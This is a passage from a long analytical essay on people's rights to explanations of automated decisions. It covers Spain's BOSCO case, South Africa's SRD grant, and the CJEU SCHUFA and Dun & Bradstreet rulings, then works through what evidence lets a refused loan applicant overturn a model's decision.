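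This argument is largely right for a widow who appeals, since the decree and proof of her circumstances are better evidence than any code. But it applies only if she suspects a mistake. If a refusal arrives without reasons, she may well conclude that she misunderstood the conditions. The two documents also have limits. A specification describes what a program is supposed to do, and test cases cover only the situations somebody thought of, so a program can match both and still fail an applicant whose situation nobody anticipated.

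The government based its security argument on two official assessments. A senior information technology official warned that attackers could search the code for a weakness nobody else had noticed. They might then gain access to databases that record people's income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, alter the records, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state security body, argued that releasing any program's source code makes its vulnerabilities more serious.

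In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. The judges accepted that disclosure carries risks, but they considered that designers can generally foresee these and build in stronger protection. They also objected that the government's argument would apply to every public program and so amount to an automatic veto (Civio, 2025). Outside scrutiny may improve security by exposing weaknesses, as happened with Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app. The code contains the rules for handling applications, so releasing it does not release applicants' data.

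These are good answers to a blanket refusal but weaker answers to the specific danger, because designers may not have removed a risk that they could have foreseen in 2017. The judges acknowledged that the security benefits of openness were as hypothetical as the harms. Their decision depended on how much weight they gave to the public interest in openness.

The court accepted the first part of the government's intellectual property argument, that copyright covered BOSCO. Civio had claimed that BOSCO was in effect a regulation written in computer language, and Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations. The court instead treated BOSCO as a tool for checking conditions that the law lays down elsewhere, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. But the court held that copyright does not by itself justify secrecy, because Spanish transparency law requires judges to weigh the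 likely harm from disclosure against the interest in access. The government had pointed only to a possible risk of harm. According to Civio, the judges also gave the government's copyright less weight because a public body owned the program and had no plans to sell it. That reasoning would be less useful against a private supplier such as the companies in Wisconsin and Houston.

The court noted, in favour of access, that BOSCO decides automatically without giving reasons and that no independent authority checks such programs. It also mentioned a "multiplier effect". A faulty line of code can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, whereas a clerk who misreads a form harms one.

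The ruling entitles Civio to the code, but it is unclear whether Civio has received it. The foundation publishes documents from the case on a page titled *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The page includes the functional description and the test cases from 2019, but as of August 2026 it did not list the source code or record its delivery. Civio made all its known findings about BOSCO without the code.

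### Money in the bank as proof of income

Neither payslips nor source code would solve the problem with South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, when the pandemic had raised unemployment, for people aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays 370 rand a month. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations of April 2022 restricted applications to an online form and in many cases treated the automated decision as definitive. The system checked each applicant's bank account and government databases. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though some former recipients may have found work or never reapplied.

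One test for income was whether any money had entered the applicant's bank account. Deposits are easier to check than income and are often a reasonable proxy for it, but a deposit may be a loan, or money the applicant received on behalf of someone without an account. Press Portal's *SRD Grant Future In Spotlight As Treasury Challenges Court Order* (2026) reports that the process often excluded people who had occasional help from friends or relatives.

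Suppose that Sipho's sister sends him money for a funeral, and the system refuses him the grant because of the deposit. The bank's record is accurate, so he has no error to correct. He may even know how the check works. He needs a chance to explain where the money came from to an official who has the power to accept the explanation, and he loses that chance if the deposit is treated as conclusive. Leila could at least disprove the average with payslips, if she had kept them.

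Other applicants faced ordinary errors in the data. Gaffley describes the databases as outdated and full of mistakes, which probably made some unemployed people appear to have jobs. Appeals, too, could only be made online. According to Roberts (2026), the organisations that challenged the system cited an error rate of 33 per cent in the databases and a rejection rate of 99 per cent for appeals. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit. An appeal decided on the same records will usually repeat the same mistake. The high rejection rate could also mean that most appeals were weak, though that is hard to believe if the databases were anywhere near as unreliable as the organisations claim.

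The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants brought the case in the North Gauteng High Court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala ruled in January that several of the regulations were unconstitutional and invalid, including, Gaffley notes, those that authorised the bank and database checks. Twala also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income threshold over time.

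The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the state estimated that expanding the grant as ordered would cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The judges asked whether the online system shut out people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough. They reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the social development department cannot complete its plans for a permanent income benefit until the court rules. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

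The strongest reason for the bank check is that the state cannot interview millions of people every month, and some applicants do have income that they fail to mention. But the 139 billion rand estimate covers the whole order, including larger payments and a higher threshold, so it is a poor guide to the cost of letting people explain a deposit. The two organisations also accuse the government of deliberately using administrative barriers to keep spending down, according to another report on allAfrica. Whether or not that is true, money saved by refusing people who qualify cannot count as a benefit of checking who qualifies.

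### Who can use published rules or code

Publishing a rule helps a person if she already has the facts it applies to. If the department had explained in one line of Leila's letter that it had spread her annual income evenly over the year, she would have known what to dispute and which documents to look for. The department could have done this without disclosing anything about the software. But Leila would still have been missing her lost payslips, so a published rule protects people much better if the authority also has to prove the debt.

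The Spanish widow could already read the decree, but she did not know the reason for her own refusal, such as which condition she failed to meet according to BOSCO and what figure it used. The source code would show her how the program treats any income it receives from the tax database, but not what the database held about her. Even if she could read code, she would still have to ask the ministry for her record.

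Organisations such as Civio can do more with code. They can compare it with the decree condition by condition, and run it on invented applicants to see where its results depart from the rules. If they find that it mishandles widows, the finding covers every widow the program refused, including those who never complained. Lawyers could then cite the finding in individual appeals, so that an applicant would no longer seem to be relying on her word alone. But this work takes skill, money and patience. Civio spent seven years in the dispute, and few people could wait that long for help with an electricity bill.

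Finding such a flaw also helps claimants only if someone has to act on it. Tribunal members in Australia identified the flaw in averaging well before the government stopped using it. The Spanish judgment leaves a similar gap, because Civio asked the court only for access to the code. Even full disclosure would not oblige the ministry to reopen applications that BOSCO had wrongly refused.

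## What European law makes a company explain after a refused phone contract

Civio used Spain's transparency law to seek the code of a public program. A person refused by a private company can instead use the GDPR to seek the reasons. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy.

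### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU treats the article as a prohibition that applies by default, so it protects people even if they don't object.

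The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

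The GDPR mentions explanations in its preamble but not in Article 22, and a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law and creates no rights. For this reason the legal scholars Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. The CJEU later found such a right in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. This information helps when the model is hidden. Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which helps when the inputs are hidden.

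### When a credit score counts as the decision

Credit agencies could argue that neither article applied to them, because they only supply a score and somebody else decides what to do with it. The CJEU ruled on this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German case usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden.

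If SCHUFA had been right, OQ could have asked both SCHUFA and the bank for an explanation and received none. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have said that it had made no decision, and the bank, which had made the decision, could explain only that the score was too low. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), this gap in protection was one of the CJEU's two main reasons for ruling against SCHUFA. The other was the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

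The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The National Law Review reports that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for scoring.

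Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how someone else uses it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another also reads such applicants' payslips and refuses 60. The score counts as a decision at the first bank but may not at the second. A rejected applicant sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell which kind of bank refused her. She also needs to know how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated, but the word "strongly" does not specify this.

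### What Dun & Bradstreet told CK

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

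In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

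The Vienna court noticed that the information contradicted the refusal. The score that CK received showed very good credit standing, but the operator had learned that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet had apparently explained a result that could not have caused the refusal.

A statement that the facts were weighted equally would explain little, even if it described the right score. In a hypothetical system of this kind, the agency awards up to 100 points for each of four facts, averages them, and rates anyone below 60 as a bad risk.

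| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 60 |
| Address | 10 |
| Time at address | 70 |
| Payment record | 80 |
| Average | 55 |

All four facts count equally, but the address lowers the average most. If the agency had awarded 30 points for it, the average would have been exactly 60 and the applicant would have passed. She cannot work this out from the weights, because they show how the agency combined the points but not how it awarded them.

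An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK needed, including the data about her that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as ages 30 to 39. The expert also wanted the company to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. This would have brought her close to being able to recompute her score, which the Houston teachers could not do.

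### What the company had to explain

The CJEU required less mathematics than the expert had proposed. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her personal data the company used. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not providing this explanation. The judges linked the right to an explanation to Article 22, because people cannot fully exercise their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

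Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself. Someone given forty coefficients and no guidance might have the whole model and still not know why the operator refused her. This is a good reason to require more than a formula, but a weaker reason to withhold it, since CK could have taken it to a statistician. The judgment relies on guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose its full algorithm, so an applicant with expert help may receive less than she could use.

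The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, but did not require one. This is a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output. In the invented example, the agency could tell the applicant that she would have passed with an address worth 30 points. She might then discover that the agency had used an address she left years ago. But a counterfactual explanation can miss the mistake, for instance if it is about the address when the false entry is in the payment record.

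CK also needs the right to check her data, which comes from a different part of Article 15. If she learns that her address lowered the score but cannot see which address the company holds, she is in much the same position as Marta, who knew the points table but not what was in her file. The CJEU added that CK should have access to the profile the operator actually received, and that the company had to explain any difference between that profile and the result she had been told.

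The Vienna court had also worried that a company could supply false information. Under the CJEU's ruling, a false explanation is unlawful because the explanation must describe what the company actually did. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, and without something similar CK has no obvious way to detect a false explanation. She could see that something was wrong only because a very good score does not fit with a refusal, and a false explanation that matched the refusal would have been much harder for her to notice.

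### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

A company cannot withhold all information from the applicant to protect a trade secret. If it claims one, it must now hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's personal data. The authority or court may order full or partial disclosure, but no more than she needs to exercise her rights effectively.

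An Austrian court can therefore demand the kind of information that the Wisconsin justices never obtained about COMPAS. The weakness of the European procedure is that the official who sees the weights knows little about CK's life, and CK may see only a summary. If the weights penalise people who moved to escape a violent partner, the official might not realise that this matters to her.

### What CK could argue afterwards

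Before the judgment, CK could say that she paid her bills, but she could not connect that to anything Dun & Bradstreet had done. An explanation that met the CJEU's standard would let her object more specifically. She could show that some of the data about her was false, or point out that Dun & Bradstreet had given her one result and the phone operator a different one. If the explanation showed that her payment record was not used, she could argue that it was better evidence about her than the habits of people who live nearby.

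This last objection matters most. Huang and Grote's patient could not tell whether the model had already considered his thalassemia. The judgment gives an applicant a way to find out whether a model considered a particular fact about them.

CK would still struggle to show that the system weighs addresses badly in general, because she would need data about many other people and whether they paid. The credit agency can correct a score, but only the operator can give her a contract, and the judgment does not require the operator to do so. The CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found in her favour, so the judgment will probably help later applicants more than it helped her.

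### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

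Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would apply even if an employee at the phone company read the score and then refused CK, provided the refusal was based on the score. In other respects it is narrower than the GDPR. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a simple points table could fall outside it. Article 86 also contains no right to contest the decision, and its right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

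It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers amended the Act in June 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027, which both the Council and the Parliament had supported in negotiations, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). But Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, so read literally, the right might already apply. A company could argue that the right depends on the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and that nobody can invoke it yet because lawmakers postponed those rules too. An applicant can safely count on Article 86 only from December 2027.

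### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would begin with the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. CK's operator could easily have asked an employee to look at her application, which counts against a claim of necessity under the present article but would not under the proposal. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

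Supporters in industry regard the change as a clarification. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, objects to it. She told Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. Her objection has force, since the company could design its service so that no human has time to review each application. But a phone company with a million applicants does have a reason to automate, and the right to contest matters more to a rejected applicant than the company's legal basis for automating.

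The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have turned against the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's February draft appeared to drop them. A revised text followed in May. The Council's presidency then took a planned vote off the agenda, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, and member states agreed on a position only on 21 October. Summaries of that position by the Society for Computers & Law and in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) list many changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. This suggests that the Council left the article unchanged, though the summaries may have omitted a change.

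The Council cannot start negotiating with the European Parliament until the Parliament agrees its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Article 22 therefore remains in force in December 2026, and its rewrite is still a proposal.

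Lewis Silkin reports that the Council's text would also let a company refuse a request for personal data if it can show "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many similar requests solely to harm it. Someone like CK, who asks for her data to contest a refusal, should be safe from this, because the CJEU has described contesting as a main purpose of the right to information. But a company might still use the rule to delay her.

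### Whether people need explanations

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers a moral argument for such rights in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues that people who live under powerful institutions whose rules they did not write have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to pursue their own aims within these institutions and to speak for themselves when someone decides about them. This requires knowing the rules and how they were applied. That knowledge helps people plan before a decision, and notice mistakes and hold someone responsible for them afterwards. CK could not do these things because she did not know whether to pay off a debt, correct an address or accuse the company of an error.

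On this view, an explanation is valuable because of what a person can do with it. Critics can therefore agree that self-advocacy matters but deny that explanations of algorithms help people much with it, or that algorithms deserve special treatment.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that human decision makers are opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely say that he refused an applicant because of her debts when her accent influenced him more. Courts accept stated reasons from people, so Zerilli and his colleagues consider it a double standard to demand the inner workings of a machine. They think machines should still give explanations, which should resemble the practical reasons that people give one another.

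Much of this is compatible with the CJEU's ruling, which requires a company to explain the principles behind its decision in plain language, but not the algorithm's inner workings. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human institutions. If a bank's staff refuse people without giving reasons, it supports requiring them to explain their decisions. If a bank officer cites an applicant's debts, she can contest that reason even if it was not his real motive. If she shows that she has no debts, he must change his mind or find another reason.

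The CJEU holds machine decisions to a higher standard than human ones in one respect, because the explanation must describe the procedure actually applied. Nobody can fully enforce that against a loan officer. This double standard isn't obviously unfair if it follows from what can be checked. A company can rerun its software on the same data and see what changes, but the officer cannot repeat an interview to find out whether the applicant's accent affected the decision.

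Other critics doubt that explanations help the people who receive them. They include Elanor Taylor, Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo, and Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg. One of their objections is that laypeople cannot use explanations of complex systems. Most applicants would not understand a full explanation, and a short one has to leave things out, possibly including the mistake. It might also sound reasonable enough to persuade someone to accept a wrong decision.

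This objection is strong against explanations of how a complex model works internally, but weaker against a list of the facts a company used, since CK needs no training to recognise an old address. She can also pass an explanation to a lawyer or an organisation. But most applicants couldn't work through a list of several hundred facts, and many will never ask for one, so the right mainly helps people with time, confidence or a good adviser.

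The critics' other main objection is that independent safety testing protects people better than explanations do. Patients take medicines without knowing how they work because regulators require trials to show that the medicines are safe and effective. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 reliable applicants. If explanations enable one in ten of them to overturn the refusal, 8 people benefit, whereas 40 benefit if testing leads the company to halve its errors, including people who would never have complained.

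A society can have both, and in this example explanations would still help 4 of the 40 people whom the better model wrongly refused. The choice becomes harder if a duty to explain pushes companies towards simpler, less accurate models. If a simpler model wrongly refused 100 people and 10 of them contested the decision successfully, 90 would remain without a contract, more than the original 80. The CJEU did not require simpler models, but a company that finds its own system hard to explain may choose one.

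Testing is also less informative about credit than about medicines. A lender learns which of its customers failed to pay, but not normally whether the people it refused would have paid. It therefore knows least about wrongful refusals, the kind of error CK complained about. It could learn more by accepting some low-scoring applicants at random, at the cost of some unpaid bills. Otherwise, it has to rely partly on rejected applicants to point out its mistakes, and they can do this much better if they know why it refused them.

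## What evidence lets a loan applicant overturn a refusal

An explanation that satisfies the CJEU tells an applicant how a company reached its decision, but she also needs evidence that the decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses Nadia a loan because its model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.73, below the bank's threshold of 0.80. What she has to prove depends on what counts as a wrong refusal.

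### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways the refusal can be wrong. They call it normatively incorrect if Nadia would have repaid the loan, because the bank's own principle is to lend to people who repay. They call it epistemically incorrect if more than 80 per cent of people with her true inputs repay, because the bank has then misjudged how likely someone in her position is to repay.

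In their notation, y is 1 if Nadia would repay and 0 if she would not, and p(x) is the true probability of repayment for someone with her inputs x. As before, the hat marks an estimate and the tilde marks the values on file.

| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Right about Nadia | y = 1 |
| Warranted by her inputs | p(x) > τ |
| Actually made by the bank | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Suppose the estimate is exactly right, and 100 people share Nadia's inputs. Of these, 73 would repay and 27 would not. Refusing all 100 is justified on their inputs, because 0.73 is below 0.80, but the refusal is wrong about 73 of them. The bank accepts those mistakes because it considers the 27 defaults worse. Nadia cannot win by insisting that she would have repaid. She may well be right, but most of the other 99 would also be right if they said the same, and nobody can check because the bank never made the loan. She needs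 evidence that either corrects the 0.73 or sets her apart from the others.

### Why an explanation shows only an error nearby

Many researchers expect explanations to supply this evidence when people combine them with common sense. If an explanation shows that the model treats a higher income as a bad sign, for example, something seems to have gone wrong. Freiesleben and his co-authors examine three common methods:

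- A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output.
- LIME varies the applicant's inputs slightly and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, which shows whether each input raises or lowers the estimate near her.
- Anchors finds a rule, such as "two or more open debts", under which similar applicants nearly always get the same decision, whatever their other inputs.

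One test of the methods used a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that requesting a larger loan improved the estimate. It is hard to see why borrowing 38 more would make anyone a safer customer. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the bank should correct the model and still refuse the applicant.

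The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and deliberately used an overfitted model, which had learned accidental details of its training data. The model was right in 68 per cent of test cases. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70 per cent of the borrowers were good risks.

To prove the general point with a simpler example, suppose there is one input, x, between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. A faulty model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so its estimate rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0.

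| Input x | True probability | Estimate | Model's decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | approve | refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that a tiny change would have led to approval. She can reasonably infer that one of two nearly identical applicants got the wrong decision, but the mistake was approving the other applicant.

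LIME and Anchors fail with the same model. At x = 0.60, LIME shows that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the opposite of the truth, yet the model correctly approves everyone near that point. At x = 0.55, Anchors may produce the rule that the model approves anyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone who knows that applicants with x below 0.5 should be refused can see that this rule covers wrong approvals, but the approval at 0.55 is correct.

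Common sense can also mislead. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the older one can legally sign, and very high incomes sometimes come with irregular pay. Most models make some errors, so proof that a model wrongly refused an applicant similar to Nadia gives her little reason to think it wrongly refused her. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, so a bank could lawfully explain its decision with one and still leave her without grounds for reversing it.

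### A debt that the bank counted twice

Suppose Nadia finds the same car loan listed twice in her file. She sends proof that she has only one, the bank removes the duplicate and runs the application again, and the estimate rises to 0.84. The bank should now approve her.

Nadia can make this argument without knowing how the model works. Freiesleben and his co-authors assume that the model decides correctly when it has the right inputs. If replacing the false inputs with Nadia's true ones changes the decision, then her true inputs did not warrant the refusal. The assumption is strong, but the bank can hardly reject it, because it relied on the same model to refuse her. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish whether she will repay.

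The correction has to change the decision. If it raised the estimate only to 0.76, Nadia would have proved a mistake, but the refusal would stand. A full check might also reveal errors in her favour. If the bank had failed to record a missed payment, correcting both errors might bring her back below 0.80.

Many applicants would not find the duplicate, because they know only the information they supplied themselves. The other information may come from a credit history or from public records, which sometimes belong to another person with the same name. Freiesleben and his colleagues therefore want applicants to see the information the bank used and to test the model with other values.

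### A job contract the model never considered

Now suppose the file is correct, but Nadia has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month. The model uses only her present income. The contract is overruling evidence if her inputs warrant refusal on their own but approval when combined with the contract.

Whether it is strong enough depends on who else has such a contract. Of the 100 people with Nadia's inputs, 73 would repay and 27 would not. If 40 of the 73 and 8 of the 27 have similar contracts, the repayment rate among people with contracts is

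40 / (40 + 8) = 0.83,

which is above the threshold. If 12 of the 27 had contracts, the rate would be 40/52, or 0.77, and the bank could accept her evidence and still refuse her. In both versions the model's 0.73 is correct for the whole group.

Freiesleben and his co-authors appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the estimates are the best possible. This is true if the bank approves applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but it can fail if the threshold is 0.80. Suppose that 81 of 100 applicants would repay. A bank that approves them all makes 19 mistakes. If new evidence divides them into 50 people with a repayment rate of 0.90 and 50 with a rate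 of 0.72, the bank approves only the first group and makes 41 mistakes, of which 5 are wrong approvals and 36 are wrong refusals.

The extra evidence still helps the bank. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a customer who would have repaid, and on that scale its losses fall from 76 to 56. The theorem applies only to the cost of mistakes, so their number can still rise. A bank that asked every applicant about job contracts might therefore refuse more reliable people than before. Nadia doesn't face this problem because she offers the contract only after a refusal, when it can only help her.

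In practice, the bank probably has no figures on job contracts. Nadia has to persuade a reviewer that hers makes enough of a difference, and the reviewer may worry that she could lose the job during a trial period. The bank also has to remember that she chose what to send and might not mention, for example, that she is about to take out a second loan. This kind of evidence comes closest to showing that Nadia herself would repay, but it leaves the most to the reviewer's judgement.

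### When equally good models disagree

Even if Nadia has no error to correct and no new evidence, she might learn that another model would have approved her. Developers choose how to prepare the data and which type of model to use, and some types also depend on random numbers during training. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that any model that makes errors could in principle have made them about different people. Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of a murder.

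Suppose that the bank trains 100 equally good models on the same data, and that 64 refuse Nadia and 36 approve her. Her inputs warrant either refusal or approval:

- If they warrant refusal, the 36 models that approve her are wrong, so a model drawn at random is wrong with probability 0.36.
- If they warrant approval, the 64 models that refuse her are wrong, so a model drawn at random is wrong with probability 0.64.

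Nobody knows which is true, but in both cases

P(wrong) ≥ min(0.64, 0.36) = 0.36.

Freiesleben and his colleagues prove this bound assuming that her inputs are correct and that the bank drew its model at random from the possible ones. The bound would not apply if the bank had a good reason to prefer its own model.

The bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decides. The bank has already chosen its model, which is one of the 64 that refused Nadia. All 64 are right if her inputs warrant refusal and wrong if they warrant approval. The probability that the bank's model is wrong about her inputs is therefore the probability that they warrant approval, which the vote alone does not determine.

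For example, suppose that an expert examines the case and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Nadia's inputs warrant approval. A model drawn at random would be wrong with probability

0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.388,

but the refusal she actually received is wrong with probability 0.10. She cannot claim that there is at least a 36 per cent chance that this refusal was mistaken. She can claim that the bank's way of choosing a model exposed her to at least that much risk.

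Freiesleben and his co-authors count disagreement among equally good models as evidence that can justify a reversal, since there is no more reason to trust one model than another. This seems too generous when 64 of the 100 models refuse the applicant, because a bank that followed the majority would still refuse her. Her argument would be better if 64 models approved her and the bank happened to use one of the other 36. Unanimous refusal would reduce the bound to zero, but it wouldn't prove the bank right, because all the models learned from the same data and could share a mistake.

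Some researchers deny that choosing among equally good models is arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) adopts a definition under which a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision maker's purposes, and all of these models serve them. The bank needed some model, and any choice would have disappointed someone. But none of this gives Nadia a reason why the bank used a model that refused her when others would have served it just as well.

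The number of models that disagree also depends on what counts as equally good. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that the apparent arbitrariness changes drastically with the dataset and with how much extra error the researchers tolerate, so a bank that sets this tolerance influences the evidence that applicants can use against it. Disagreement may also be rare. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied models that predict reoffending by prison inmates and found much more agreement than the theoretical worst case suggests. If 98 of the 100 models refused Nadia, her bound would be only 0.02. Work cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that disagreement is greatest near the threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

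Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. At a bank, this would mean approving everyone whom at least one model approves. Nadia would get her loan, but so would someone whom 99 of 100 models refuse, and the bank might respond by raising its threshold. Frohnapfel and her colleagues would instead have staff look more closely at people on whom the models disagree. They argue that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons, and that figures on disagreement would help developers do this. No court has tested this interpretation. Developers would give the information to the bank, whereas Freiesleben and his colleagues want the applicant to receive it too.

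### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for starting a review than for reversing a decision, so weak evidence can still help Nadia if she only wants a review at first. The duplicated debt meets the standard for reversal once the new estimate is 0.84. The job contract should start a review, in which someone decides how much it proves. The disagreement among the models might justify a review, but it shouldn't settle the outcome.

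If the bank demanded proof of error before it reviewed a refusal, Nadia would have to do the investigation herself. But the standard for starting a review cannot be too low either. If every strange counterfactual led to a full review, a bank with an erratic model might have to review most of its refusals. That may be a good reason to replace the model, but until then the reviewers would have little time for errors like the duplicated debt.

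Counterfactuals are stronger evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was the subject of a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. His case depended on whether a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his disorder had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work. He had earlier job reports to support this, but another applicant with the same result might not. If a company's system would have given an applicant an interview had he been white, that alone may be enough. He does not need to show that the prediction was inaccurate, because the employer was not allowed to use his race. Freiesleben and his co-authors set such ethical objections aside, so their argument about nearby errors does not weaken this use of counterfactuals.

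Counterfactuals can also direct attention to the right fact, such as the vegan diet behind the prediction for Huang and Grote's patient Yaojun. But many counterfactuals are true at the same time, and the company chooses which to provide. Nadia's bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a higher income, which would not help her find the duplicated debt. Philosophers call choosing explanations that suit the company "explanation hacking". The company cannot realistically provide every relevant counterfactual either. A system might reject a black woman and still reject her if it changed only her race or only her sex, but accept her if it changed both. Two such characteristics give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

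### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote would let applicants choose the changes themselves, up to a limited number. Stewart proposes a similar right with a limit of 50 queries, which people could request within 30 days of a refusal. The company would have to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision. Nadia's results might look like this:

| Change to Nadia's application | Estimate |
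|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Second entry for the car loan removed | 0.84 |
| Loan increased by 500 | 0.81 |
| Job title reworded | 0.73 |

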